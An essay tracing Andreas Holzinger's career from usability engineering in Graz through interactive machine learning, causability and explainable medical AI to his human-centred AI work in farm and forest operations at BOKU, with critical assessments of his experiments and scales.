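# Andreas Holzinger: his career from Graz to the Human-Centered AI Lab at BOKU University Vienna

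## Who is Andreas Holzinger, and how did he come to computer science?

Andreas Holzinger is an Austrian computer scientist who works on keeping human experts involved in machine learning and making its results explainable to them. He has been full professor of digital transformation in smart farm and forest operations at BOKU University (the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences, Vienna) since 1 March 2022, according to his profile at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz). BOKU's profile, *Andreas Holzinger*, lists him in the Institute of Forest Engineering, with an office in Tulln, Lower Austria. Before this appointment, he spent most of his career in Graz, largely in medical informatics, and held a visiting post in Edmonton from 2019 to 2022.

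Most of Holzinger's work concerns explainable AI and human-in-the-loop systems. *Explainable AI* means methods that show a person why a model produced a given result. In a *human-in-the-loop* system, a person can change what an algorithm does while it is learning or deciding, as when a pathologist corrects a doubtful label and so alters the next round of training. His Graz team set out the reasoning for both in the Medical University of Graz's *Research focus on Human-Computer-Interaction for Medicine and Healthcare*. Statistical machine learning beats people at certain medical tasks, but the models are often so complex that nobody can tell how they reached a result. The team argues that human experts can help because they bring experience, a grasp of context and implicit knowledge.

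The two ideas don't always go together. A doctor may receive an explanation but have no power to change the model, or may correct a model that offers no explanation. People also use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely than the definition allows. In a project summary among BOKU's *Latest Projects*, it means combining the advantages of human experts with those of AI, a description that would fit almost any software used by a competent person.

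The profiles at TU Graz and BOKU both credit him with having "pioneered" interactive machine learning with a human in the loop. So does *Andreas Holzinger*, the profile at SBA Research, a Viennese research centre on whose scientific board he sits. The three profiles are worded almost identically, so they probably come from one text and shouldn't count as independent judgements. A shorter entry in BOKU's staff directory, also titled *Andreas Holzinger*, says only that he "works in the field".

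### From electronics to a licence to teach

Holzinger recounts his early years in *Milestones 1975-2005*, a chronology on his old staff pages at the Medical University of Graz. By his own account, he spent his pocket money on electronic components as a schoolboy. In 1978 he chose to become a radio and television technician, the nearest thing to practical "multimedia technology" he could find. In 1980 he came across a Sinclair ZX80, a home computer with one kilobyte of working memory. Two years later he was writing small learning programs in BASIC on a Commodore 64, and the idea of learning by computer stayed with him.

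By 1987 he was studying electrical engineering and had come across FORTRAN, Pascal and Modula-2. He says he became convinced that year that graphical interfaces would spread, and that technology and "human aspects" had to come together. In 1993 the growth of the internet made him want to use computers for teaching, which led him to psychology, media education and cognitive science, which he describes as a cooperation of computer science, neuroscience and psychology. The chronology lists no degree in computer science, and he seems to have reached the subject from electronics, through teaching and psychology. His account is retrospective and rather neat, but it stops in 2005, before explainable AI became his subject, so he didn't write it to fit that later label.

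The invitation to Holzinger's inaugural lecture, BOKU's *Antrittsvorlesung von Andreas Holzinger* (2022), lists him as "Univ.Prof. Ing. Mag. Mag. Dr." Austria-Forum's *Andreas Holzinger*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on whose editorial board he has served, gives the degrees as Mag.phil., Mag.rer.nat. and Dr.phil. A Magister is roughly a master's degree, and he holds two, one of them in the natural sciences. "Ing." is an Austrian professional title for engineers, separate from the university degrees. Neither page gives the subjects or years of the Magister degrees or the training behind the "Ing.", and neither mentions a schoolteacher's qualification.

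He did teach, though, giving a one-hour weekly course in the summer semester of 1998/99. The university's records list it as TU Graz's *Interdisziplinäre Einführung in multimediales Lernen*, an interdisciplinary introduction to multimedia learning. Its eight modules started with information theory and went on to psychophysics (how physical stimuli relate to sensation), the acquisition of knowledge, and computers in the classroom.

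Holzinger received his doctorate from the University of Graz in 1998. TU Graz describes it as a Ph.D. "with a topic in Cognitive Science". *Andreas Holzinger* (2019), a biography on the website of Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, calls it a Ph.D. in cognitive science. TU Graz's wording is safer because the degree was a Dr.phil.

In 2003 TU Graz granted him the *habilitation*, a postdoctoral qualification to teach a subject independently at an Austrian or German university. His chronology lists the subject as "Applied Information Processing", Academia Europaea as applied computer science, and his TU Graz profile as computer science. These are probably different translations of one German title.

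Under Austrian law as it stood in 2024, a university's rectorate may grant an applicant a *venia docendi*, a licence to teach a whole scientific or artistic subject (JUSLINE, *§ 103 UG Habilitation*). The holder may teach that subject freely at the university, use its facilities to do so, and supervise and assess academic theses. Holzinger received his licence under an older law, the University Organisation Act of 1993.

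The title that came with such a licence was *Universitätsdozent*, shortened to Univ.-Doz. For example, the University of Innsbruck's official gazette, the *Mitteilungsblatt* (May 2003), announces a teaching licence "als Universitätsdozent" for internal medicine. The same issue announces another candidate's habilitation colloquium, a discussion that the 1993 act required to be public.

A habilitation gives permission to teach a whole subject and to judge other people's theses, and candidates must also prove themselves as teachers, as the University of Linz explains in *Andreas Auinger Presented with Habilitation Certificate*. Both Academia Europaea and Austria-Forum gloss Holzinger's as a "second Ph.D.", which conveys the amount of research involved. Under TU Graz's present rules, the *Habilitationsverfahren Richtlinie*, a candidate who submits a collection of papers must show an independent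 achievement that substantially extends knowledge of the field, set the papers in the existing literature, and specify his or her own share in any with several authors. But the habilitation is not a second doctorate, since a Ph.D. is a degree that normally marks the end of supervised training. Holzinger's own English rendering in the chronology, "Associate Professor", is also misleading because it suggests a job rather than a licence.

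### Usability, his first research field

By 1998 he had settled on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, and from 1999 he applied it to medicine. *eLearning*, an early paper he wrote with Martin Ebner, then at TU Graz's institute for concrete construction, discusses what the internet changes for learners and teachers. It gives Holzinger's address as the Institute for Medical Informatics at the University of Graz. In 2005 he became chair of the Austrian Computer Society's working group on human-computer interaction and usability engineering, and founded two special interest groups, HCI4MED for medicine and HCI4EDU for education.

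*Usability* is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily given users can reach given goals with a product in a given setting. The definition follows the international standard ISO 9241-11 and has three measures:

- Effectiveness: how accurately and completely people reach their goals.
- Efficiency: what reaching them costs in time or effort.
- Satisfaction: how people feel about using the product.

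None of these depends on the product alone. The same hospital screen may be usable for an experienced nurse on a quiet ward and nearly useless for a new nurse at night. Holzinger later modelled *causability* on this definition. He uses the term for the measurable extent to which an explanation gives a person causal understanding in a given setting.

His best illustration of the early field is *Usability Engineering Methods for Software Developers* (Holzinger, 2005), a four-page guide in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. In it he lists five characteristics instead of three measures: learnability, efficiency, memorability, a low error rate and satisfaction. Efficiency and satisfaction are on both lists, and a low error rate comes close to effectiveness. Learnability concerns how well someone copes on the first day, and memorability how well they cope after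 a long break. He notes that the five can conflict, so developers may accept a slower start for users in exchange for long-term efficiency.

The guide compares six methods. *Inspection methods* do without end users, while *test methods* need them. His ratings, slightly shortened, are these:

| Method | Type | End users | Evaluators | Phase | Time | Expertise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
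| Heuristic evaluation | Inspection | none | 3+ | all | low | medium |
| Cognitive walkthrough | Inspection | none | 3+ | all | medium | high |
| Action analysis | Inspection | none | 1–2 | design | high | high |
| Thinking aloud | Test | 3+ | 1 | design | high | medium |
| Field observation | Test | 20+ | 1+ | final testing | medium | high |
| Questionnaires | Test | 30+ | 1 | all | low | low |

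In a heuristic evaluation, three to five specialists separately check each element of the interface against a list of accepted design principles. They compare notes only after everyone has finished, so that they don't influence each other's judgement. The method is quick and works at every stage, but specialists can dwell on one part of a design and miss another, and they can't report needs that only the real users know about.

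A cognitive walkthrough simulates, step by step, what a user would do and think during one task. Its weakness is that a badly chosen task biases everything that follows. Action analysis breaks a task into single movements, such as moving the mouse to a menu, and calculates how long each one takes. The predictions are precise, but the work is slow, and often only the people who did the analysis can understand the results.

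In Holzinger's judgement, thinking aloud "may be the single most valuable usability engineering method". Users say what they are thinking while they work, so the evaluator can hear where they have misunderstood the system. They have to speak during the task because a later report would depend on memory. Many people find this unnatural and tiring. Talking also makes some users concentrate harder and work faster, which makes the method unsuitable for most measurements of performance. Having two people work together and talk to each other reduces the awkwardness.

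Field observation means visiting people at work and taking notes as unobtrusively as possible. Holzinger thinks it mainly reveals usability catastrophes, which are so glaring that one viewing is enough. He therefore advises against routinely recording video. Analysing a tape takes about ten times as long as the test itself, and he thinks evaluators should use that time to test more people. Questionnaires can measure satisfaction and anxiety, which are hard to measure otherwise, but they collect opinions about the interface and find fewer problems than the other methods. He gives precedence to people's actual behaviour when it conflicts with their own account of it.

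He advises starting before anyone builds a prototype. Changes at the end of the design cycle are expensive, so developers ignore recommendations that come late. He wants developers to combine inspection with tests, and to back up questionnaires or interviews with direct methods such as thinking aloud. He calls it "an absolute must" to understand the users' task, culture and capabilities, to involve them early, and to test and revise repeatedly.

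This is a practitioner's guide and should be read as one. Holzinger ran no experiment comparing the six methods, gives no data for the ratings in the table, and presents the minimum of 30 questionnaire respondents as an opinion. The guide is useful for following his career because it shows his view that developers can't tell from the design alone what users will misunderstand. Someone who holds that view has good reason to be suspicious, later on, of an explanation that only its designers have checked.

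He practised some of this on the Virtual Medical Campus Graz, an online learning system for medicine. His web version, *Usability Engineering Methods (UEMs) for Software Developers* (Holzinger, 2005), cites two of his papers on designing the system's interface. He also taught the methods. A seminar at TU Graz opened on 7 March 2005 with his slides, *Usability Engineering for Software Developers* (Holzinger, 2005), which list the magazine article as reading. The course material includes thinking-aloud sessions and a paper mock-up of an interface.

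### Visiting posts

Alongside his work in Graz, Holzinger held a string of visiting professorships. The fullest list is in Academia Europaea's *Andreas Holzinger*, a page of positions separate from the 2019 biography. Without Edmonton, it comes to seven:

| Place | Institution | Dates | Subject as listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin | Fresenius Nations Health School | March 2002 – March 2003 | Health informatics |
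| Vienna | Executive Academy, WU Vienna | from March 2006 | Health informatics |
| London | Middlesex University | January – March 2007 | HCI-KDD for health informatics |
| Aachen | RWTH Aachen | September 2011 – February 2012 | Knowledge discovery in health informatics |
| London | University College London | February – May 2012 | HCI-KDD for health informatics |
| Vienna | TU Vienna, Faculty of Informatics | from March 2016 | Machine learning in health informatics |
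| Verona | University of Verona | March – June 2017 | Machine learning in health informatics |

The biography dates from July 2019, and the positions page was last edited in June 2021. The page still marks five posts as "present", including Edmonton, which ended in February 2022, and the headship of his Graz research unit. It also gives no end date for the two Vienna posts, so it doesn't show whether he still holds them. TU Graz gives no end date for the TU Vienna post either.

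The two records give different dates for Verona. Both call him a visiting professor there, but Academia Europaea lists a professorship of about four months, while the only stay dated in the TU Graz profile is a visit from 7 to 14 April 2017. Both could be right if he held the title for a semester and spent one week of it in Italy, but neither page confirms this. TU Graz also lists a research stay at the University of Hamburg from 18 January to 23 February 2018. An author's note from August 2012 on a book-listing page, *Person Andreas Holzinger*, adds Innsbruck to his visiting posts, without dates or a subject.

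The subjects listed for these posts seem partly retrospective. HCI-KDD, which combines human-computer interaction with knowledge discovery and data mining, is the name of his Graz research unit and expert network. By the academy's dates, he took charge of the unit in 2010 and founded the network in 2011, yet HCI-KDD is listed as the subject of a London post from early 2007. The TU Graz profile describes the posts in Aachen, Verona and at University College London all as visiting professorships for "Machine Learning & Knowledge Extraction". The places and dates are therefore better evidence than the subjects for when he turned from usability to machine learning.

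## What did his group in Graz study, and what did the post in Edmonton add?

Holzinger moved from usability to machine learning at the Medical University of Graz. Academia Europaea dates his headship of the research unit HCI-KDD from April 2010, but in 2013 he still gave his address as "Research Unit Human–Computer Interaction". By December 2014 he was signing as lead of the research unit HCI-KDD, so the unit probably took that name from the expert network he had founded in 2011. By July 2019, when Academia Europaea posted his biography, the group had become the Human-Centered AI Lab.

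In *Human–Computer Interaction and Knowledge Discovery (HCI-KDD)*, Holzinger (2013) explained why he wanted to join human-computer interaction with knowledge discovery, the search for valid, new and useful patterns in large bodies of data. Knowledge discovery researchers mostly relied on statistical methods to find patterns automatically, while researchers in human-computer interaction studied perception and judgement. Holzinger argued that a computer can't decide which patterns are interesting, because that depends on a person's task and previous knowledge, so experts need a way to steer the search. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment. In 2014, Holzinger and Igor Jurisica, who worked at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, called the same programme "interactive machine learning" in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining in Biomedical Informatics*.

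In *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, an interview in the Austrian Science Fund's magazine scilog, Holzinger says he gave a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh "almost exactly ten years ago" and proposed adding human intervention to AI. He recalls that the idea met little interest at first, which disappointed him, and that researchers then "wanted to make everything fully automatic". The interview lists a paper from 2022, which puts the lecture around 2012. Nobody else in the article confirms his account.

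### When does an algorithm need a person?

In *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, Holzinger (2016) defined interactive machine learning as the use of algorithms that interact with agents, including human ones, and improve their learning through these interactions. People intervene while the algorithm is learning, for instance by changing how it measures the similarity of two patients. In ordinary supervised learning, they label the training data beforehand and may check the results afterwards. Many systems that other researchers call "human-in-the-loop" would count as supervised learning under this definition.

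He thought a person could help most where data are scarce or where there are too many possible solutions to search. His example of scarce data is CADASIL, an inherited disease that causes strokes and affects about 5 people in 100,000. For the second case he gave three examples:

- Clustering: patient records have so many attributes that an algorithm can group them in countless ways. Holzinger compares this to cars in a showroom, which a technician might group by engine size and a mother of three by luggage space. A person can tell the algorithm which groups to split or merge.
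- Protein folding: players of the online game Foldit help to search for the structures of proteins.
- Anonymisation: before releasing patient records, a hospital can blur or remove details until each record matches at least k − 1 others. How much protection this gives depends on what an attacker already knows, and someone familiar with local conditions is best placed to judge that.

Other groups provided the experimental support for the first two, and he offered only an argument for the third. He acknowledged that there was little quantitative evidence that interactive methods worked, and practically none on how a person's input improved an algorithm. Such experiments are also hard to repeat, because researchers can't copy a human participant as they can data or code. He suspected that automatic methods dominated partly because researchers could evaluate and publish them faster.

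If the result depends on who is in the loop, a hospital can't assume that a system tested with one doctor will work as well with another. Holzinger points out that doctors often need an answer in less than five minutes. That is a good reason to want fast software, but it leaves them little time to correct an algorithm step by step.

His boldest claim was that human help greatly reduces the complexity of *NP-hard* problems, roughly those for which no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A good hint can shorten the search in a particular case, but the problem remains NP-hard, and the hint doesn't guarantee the best answer.

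### The ant-colony experiment

Holzinger's group tried such hints on the travelling-salesman problem, a standard NP-hard problem of finding the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Even 14 cities can be visited in more than six billion possible orders.

The group used *ant colony optimisation*, a method modelled on the scent trails of real ants. It works like this:

1. The program gives every edge (the direct connection between two cities) the same amount of "pheromone", which is simply a stored number.
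2. Each simulated ant starts in some city and keeps choosing an unvisited city until it has completed a round trip.
3. The program compares the trips and adds pheromone to the edges of the best one. Pheromone also evaporates, so old trails fade.
4. The ants set out again, and the cycle repeats a few hundred times.

An ant in city *i* chooses city *j* with this probability:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\tau_{ij}^{\alpha}\,(1/d_{ij})^{\beta}}{\sum_{k} \tau_{ik}^{\alpha}\,(1/d_{ik})^{\beta}}$$

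τ is the pheromone on an edge, and d is the edge's length. The sum runs over all the cities the ant hasn't visited yet. The exponents α and β set how strongly pheromone and length count. The ant favors shorter edges and edges with more pheromone.

In *Towards interactive Machine Learning (iML)* (2016), Holzinger, Plass and colleagues let a person pause the program and change the pheromone on any edge with a slider. If an ant is choosing between two edges with equal length and pheromone, each has a chance of 1/2. If the person doubles the pheromone on one of them and α is 1, its chance rises to 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. The group set β to 3, so an edge twice as long has an eighth of the weight, and the person would have to multiply its pheromone by eight to compensate. In their version of the algorithm, ants follow this formula only some of the time and otherwise take the edge with the highest score.

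The 2016 paper has one demonstration, on a map of 14 cities in Burma. With 20 ants and 250 iterations, the program did not find the shortest trip. Doubling both numbers made success more likely. Human intervention also made success more likely, with only 250 iterations. A person intervened four times, adding pheromone to the edge between cities 1 and 10 and removing it from nearby edges. But the group already knew that this edge belonged to the shortest trip, so they showed that a correct hint helps, but not whether people can supply one. They also gave no success rates, and an exact method solves a 14-city problem almost instantly.

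In *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems*, published a year later, Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2017) let the user influence the ants' choices instead of the pheromone. For example, the user could send half the ants in city C to city B and leave the rest to the usual rules. This kept users from flooding the map with pheromone. The group thanked colleagues and students for trying the program online, but published no data on how they did.

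Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2019) reported the test with participants in *Interactive machine learning*, which first appeared online in 2018. The group returned to adjusting pheromone and hid the algorithm inside a game called Traveling Snakesman. The player steers a snake around a map and tries to eat all the apples, which represent cities, as fast as possible. Whenever the snake reaches an apple, the program multiplies by five the pheromone on the edge the snake has just travelled and runs five more iterations. The players didn't realise that they were influencing an algorithm.

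Twenty-six students played 95 games on three fixed maps. For every game, the group also ran the algorithm separately without a player. These were the average lengths of the trips, in the program's own units:

| Map | Algorithm alone | Algorithm with player | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,489,802 | 4,376,091 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 36,281,285 | 35,839,125 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 44,247,654 | 43,233,334 | 2.3% |

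The differences are small but statistically significant on all three maps. The players' own routes were longer than the ones the algorithm found with their help, so the players could improve the result without solving the problem well themselves.

The experiment had several limitations. The group first multiplied the pheromone by two, which had no significant effect, and settled on five after trying other values. Larger values made the results worse because they increased the damage from players' mistakes. The statistical tests also treated each game as independent, although some students played the same map more than once. Most importantly, the group did not test a simple automatic rule, such as "go to the nearest apple", for choosing which edges to strengthen, so it is hard to say whether human judgement helped or whether any sensible boost would have done the same. The players were also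 students playing a game, so the results may not apply to doctors treating patients.

Research on the wider idea has grown since then, mostly without ant algorithms. In *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021) surveyed work from 2015 to 2020 and asked why, where and how people enter the loop, and who they are. *Human–Machine Collaborative Learning for Streaming Data-Driven Scenarios* (2025) lists medical diagnosis, anomaly detection and person re-identification among the uses of such learning.

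### Causability and the scale that measures it

Interactive learning requires the person to understand what the algorithm is doing, and this led Holzinger to ask what makes an explanation good. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, distinguish two things. *Explainability* is technical. A method highlights the parts of the data or the model that contributed to a result, for instance with a heat map laid over an image of tissue. *Causability* concerns the person, and how well an explanation helps him or her to understand causes. The three measures of usability carry over to it like this:

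| Measure | Usability | Causability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness | Do users reach their goals accurately and completely? | Does the explanation describe the result in enough detail? |
| Efficiency | How much time or effort does it cost them? | How much time and effort does the explanation take? |
| Satisfaction | How do they feel about the product? | How well did the explanation serve the decision? |

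None of the three measures tests causal understanding directly, which is a weakness. An explanation could be detailed, quick and satisfying and still be wrong about the cause.

For the paper's medical case, the group asked an experienced pathologist to justify a diagnosis of inflamed fatty liver, probably due to alcohol. He listed about a dozen findings, among them fat in roughly 30% of the tissue, swollen liver cells and slight scarring around the veins. A heat map can show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but it doesn't supply these concepts or connect them to a disease. Holzinger and his co-authors acknowledge that most machine learning works with correlations. Measuring the causability of a model's explanation requires relating the model's features to the doctor's causal account, a task they left to future research.

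They also called for a scale to measure the quality of explanations. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller introduced one, the System Causability Scale, in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2020). They modelled it on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that John Brooke devised in 1986. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the causability score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

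As an illustration, a doctor at the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's risk of coronary artery disease over ten years. The statements are slightly shortened here:

| Statement | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| The data included all relevant known causal factors, in enough detail | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| I could change the level of detail | 5 |
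| I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| I could use the explanations with what I already knew | 3 |
| I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| Most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly | 3 |
| I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| I received the explanations promptly and efficiently | 5 |

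The ratings add up to 43, so the score is 43/50, or 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2 and a respondent who is neutral about everything gives 0.6, so 0.86 doesn't mean 86%. Agreement is always the favourable answer, unlike in Brooke's questionnaire, which alternates between positive and negative statements. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will therefore raise the score.

This one rating was the scale's only test at the time of publication. It involved one doctor and a simple calculator with seven inputs, unlike the opaque models that had prompted the work. The three authors wrote that an evaluation study was under way. They also warned that the steps between the answers may not be equal, so treating the ratings as ordinary numbers is questionable, though their own formula adds them up.

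Another problem is that the scale asks doctors whether they *feel* that they have understood, so a doctor who has confidently misunderstood an explanation could give it full marks. In his 2005 advice on usability, Holzinger himself had told developers to back up questionnaires with direct methods and to trust people's behaviour over their own account of it.

Other researchers have since adapted the scale more often than they have used it as published. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), experts filled in an adapted version after each round of working with a software agent, and the researchers used the answers to prepare interview questions. *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* (2022) used two of the ten items to judge how explainable a web tool for tongue cancer prognosis was. *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2024)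 added five questions for deepfake detection. These uses suggest that people find the items handy, but they don't establish that a high score goes with real understanding. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) cautioned that doctors also need to know how a result would change after an intervention, and that measuring how causal an explanation seems may not help them with that.

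### Edmonton, July 2019 to February 2022

Holzinger was a visiting professor for explainable AI at the University of Alberta and belonged to the xAI-Lab of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton. He held the appointment for two years and eight months while remaining head of his lab in Graz. TU Graz records only one date for the visit, 1 July 2019, and his profiles don't show how long he spent in Edmonton.

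It is also unclear who he worked with in Edmonton, since the profiles name no colleague there. The paper on the System Causability Scale lists his xAI-Lab address, but his co-authors were André Carrington in Ottawa and Heimo Müller in Graz. The group had published the idea of causability in April 2019, three months before the post began, so the idea can't have come from his work in Edmonton.

*Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* (Holzinger, 2021) is the other paper with a clear link to the post, since its author's note mentions the Alberta professorship. In it, Holzinger argues that experts should be able to question a system as well as receive explanations from it. A pathologist might ask why the cells are closer together, or what the model would have concluded if they had been slightly bigger. An answer to the second question is a *counterfactual explanation*, a description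 of what would have had to be different for the model to give another result. Holzinger proposed linking such answers into a graph of "counterfactual paths" that the expert could inspect and correct. "Multi-modal" refers to the way images, genetic data and a patient's history may all contribute to one diagnosis.

In the same article he rejects the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's advice to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. He objects that this would mean giving up the best-performing methods. His objection is reasonable for medical images but less convincing for tables of patient data, because his own causability paper cites interpretable models that matched the accuracy of the best opaque ones on large sets of medical records.

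The Edmonton post seems to have given Holzinger a formal role in explainable AI and a lasting contact with the xAI-Lab. The Medical University of Graz lists the lab among his team's partners, along with the Life Sciences Discovery Center in Toronto and the Human-Centered AI Lab at the University of Technology Sydney. He seems to have continued his research mainly from Graz.

### Grants and colleagues

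The main Austrian funding for this work was a €392,774 grant from the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) for project P32554, "A Reference Model of Explainable AI for the Medical Domain". It began on 4 November 2019 and was due to run for four years, but ended on 3 July 2025. Its aim was to make existing algorithms transparent enough for a medical professional to retrace a result on demand. Holzinger didn't want to ban automatic learning or require an explanation for every result.

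The final report describes a library of explanatory patterns, a formal grammar for combining them, and criteria and benchmarks for judging explanations. It reads much like a statement of aims and gives no figures on whether doctors understood more as a result. FWF counts 99 publications from the project, but these include papers on drones and cable-road layouts in forests, so the total is a poor measure of progress on the medical model.

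The team also took part in two European projects. In FeatureCloud (2019–2024), hospitals were to train a shared model without moving patient data, by exchanging only what their local models had learned. The Graz team worked on explaining such models and on how users interact with them. AIDAVA (2022–2026) is developing an assistant for cleaning up and publishing health data. The team's task includes interfaces that let people correct the software, with explanations suited to their skill level.

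Heimo Müller, of the university's pathology institute, was Holzinger's closest partner on explanations. He worked with Holzinger on causability and the scale, and led their 2021 paper on Kandinsky Patterns, artificial pictures of simple shapes that researchers use to test whether a model has learned a concept. Kurt Zatloukal and Helmut Denk, pathologists in Graz, co-wrote the causability paper. Markus Plass worked on all three ant-colony papers and later on digital pathology.

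Anna Saranti and Bastian Pfeifer worked with Holzinger to apply causability to *graph neural networks*, which learn from data arranged as nodes and links, such as genes that interact. They also developed GNN-SubNet with him, a method for finding the parts of such a network involved in a disease. Pfeifer, at the Medical University of Graz, was the official Austrian partner in the FWF project. In 2025 he was first author of one of the project's last papers, on explaining black-box models through counterfactual paths, an idea Holzinger had sketched during his Edmonton appointment.

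## Why did he move to a chair in farm and forest operations, and what does his lab do there?

Holzinger applied for the BOKU chair while he still held the visiting post in Edmonton. He and two other candidates were due to give public lectures by video link on 14 October 2021, according to BOKU's *Einladung zu den öffentlichen Berufungsvorträgen* (2021). Each had to give a teaching lecture on precision farming and forestry, then a specialist lecture. In the title of his specialist lecture, Holzinger claimed that digital transformation in this field "needs trustworthy AI". Dimitrios Paraforos asked whether the digital era would be a dystopia or a utopia for farming and forestry. Christoph Schütz chose air traffic management, with farming and forestry as possible applications, so the committee evidently didn't insist on a background in the field. Karl Stampfer, a BOKU forest engineer who has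 since co-written many of Holzinger's papers, chaired the committee.

The province of Lower Austria supports the post as an *endowed chair*, a professorship that an outside sponsor pays for, at least at first. The invitation to the inaugural lecture, BOKU's *Digitale Transformation in der Land- und Forstwirtschaft* (2022), describes the field as still "to be developed" but doesn't state how much the funding is or how long it lasts.

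None of these documents gives Holzinger's reasons for moving, but promotion was probably one. The 2021 invitation lists him as a Univ.-Doz., the holder of a teaching licence, and the 2022 invitation lists him as a full professor. He started on 1 March 2022, just after the Edmonton post ended. He also regarded his methods as transferable. The abstract of his inaugural lecture, reproduced in SBA Research's *Inaugural lecture Andreas Holzinger*, calls them "generic" and says that the examples from forestry also transfer to agriculture.

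He gave the lecture in Tulln on 7 November 2022. He began with the threat that fires, bark beetles and climate change pose to forests, just as wood is becoming more important as a renewable resource. Holzinger argued that statistical machine learning could help, but that it needs to become more robust and more explainable. A robust model keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training data. He summed up both needs as *Hausverstand*, an Austrian word for common sense. It can be supplied by combining statistical learning with explicit knowledge, or by putting a forester in the loop. A forester may know, for instance, that a stand looks sparse because somebody thinned it last winter, which an aerial image wouldn't show.

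According to the abstract, explainability and robustness ensure that people stay in control. That conclusion is hasty, because an explanation alone doesn't let a forester stop a machine.

Holzinger had already published a paper with almost the same title, *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI* (2022), which gives concrete examples of the "forester-in-the-loop". Many Austrian forest owners work their own small plots with a chainsaw. A helmet display could show them data on each tree or suggest how to cut a trunk into the most valuable logs, while the software learned from what they did. For larger machines, the paper proposes scanning the forest beforehand so that the machine doesn't have to map its surroundings as it drives. The forester would make decisions throughout.

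In *From Industry 5.0 to Forestry 5.0*, Holzinger, Schweier and colleagues (2024) write that the aim is to support forest workers, not replace them. They also expect autonomous machines to play an important part in harvesting, and they welcome lighter machines without a cab, which would damage the soil less and take the operator out of danger. I don't think these positions contradict each other, but "support" here can mean removing someone from the work altogether.

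### Robots in the teaching forest

Holzinger returned to usability in the lab's most detailed field test. In *Robot usability in the wild*, Ehrlich-Sommer, Hörl and colleagues (2025) compared three remote-controlled robots in BOKU's 980-hectare Rosalia Teaching Forest, which they call the world's largest human-centred AI lab. The robots had to carry a *LiDAR* scanner, which measures distances with laser pulses and records the forest as a 3D point cloud. Foresters use such scans for inventories, and normally someone carries the scanner through the trees by hand.

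After five minutes of instruction, forest engineering students aged 22 to 26 drove a robot 350 metres along a forest road. They spent another half hour in open forest and an hour among denser trees and dead wood, then filled in the System Usability Scale, the questionnaire on which Holzinger had modelled his causability scale.

| Setup | Reported score (0–100) | Running time | Main trouble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
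| Handheld scanner | 78 ± 6 | not given | Carrying the equipment |
| Spot (four legs) | 78 ± 10 | 30–50 min | Fell over among young trees and branches |
| Scout (four wheels) | 88 ± 4 | 180–300 min | Stopped by objects higher than 35 cm |
| Bunker Mini (tracks) | 88 ± 5 | 130–270 min | Tipped on obstacles; stripped bark from young trees |

Spot, the robot dog made by Boston Dynamics, had been the favourite after earlier tests on an artificial course. In the forest, its sensors couldn't detect where it should step. It weighs 33 kilograms, and after a fall someone had to move it to open ground and restart it, which took up to 15 minutes. The team didn't mount the scanner on it for fear of damage. Yet the students rated it as highly as the handheld scanner. Broadly in line with Holzinger's 2005 guide, the researchers gave more weight to the falls than to the ratings. They advised against using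 Spot in forests and preferred the wheeled Scout.

The numbers are less reliable than they appear in the table. Ehrlich-Sommer and colleagues give 27 participants in one place and 28 in another. They write that all 28 tested every setup, but their results list only seven people for each. The seven scores for the Scout average 85, not 88. They also admit that some students' answers were suspiciously alike, so the students may have influenced one another.

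The data don't support the abstract's claim that all three robots reduce physical effort. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who had carried the scanner rated their exhaustion at 2.3 on average, and those who had used a robot rated it at 3.9. The team attributes the higher figure to having to lift Spot. A clearer benefit of using a robot is that the operator doesn't appear in the scan, so nobody has to edit them out.

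People drove the robots throughout, so the experiment tested very little AI. BOKU's *Infrastructure for the realistic testing of AI-supported robotic systems in challenging environments* describes a project that aims to give forest robots "common sense", but Spot's falls show that this goal is still far off.

### What accident records can explain

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Support Work Safety in Forestry* (2024) is closer to Holzinger's medical research. It uses two datasets, one of 2,481 accidents between 2005 and 2021 from the Austrian Federal Forests and one of 14,611 records from the Austrian Workers' Compensation Board. The researchers wanted to predict how serious an accident would be and find out which factors mattered.

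Only nine accidents in the first dataset were fatal, far too few for a model to learn from, so the team generated artificial fatal cases that resembled the real ones. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, recognised 470 of the 472 fatal cases in the test data. At least 463 of the 472 must have been artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on real accidents. Another model made no mistakes, but the researchers warned that it might have fitted the data too closely.

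The second dataset better showed why explanations are useful. A decision tree predicted whether an accident would lead to sick leave, with a balanced accuracy of 0.923 (the average of its accuracy on each of the two outcomes). Its readable rules showed that it relied most on the type of injury, which the researchers found doubtful given what they knew of forestry. They traced this partly to how they had converted the injury descriptions into numbers, and judged the tree a poor model of forest accidents despite its score. Without the readable rules, they would have had much less reason to question it.

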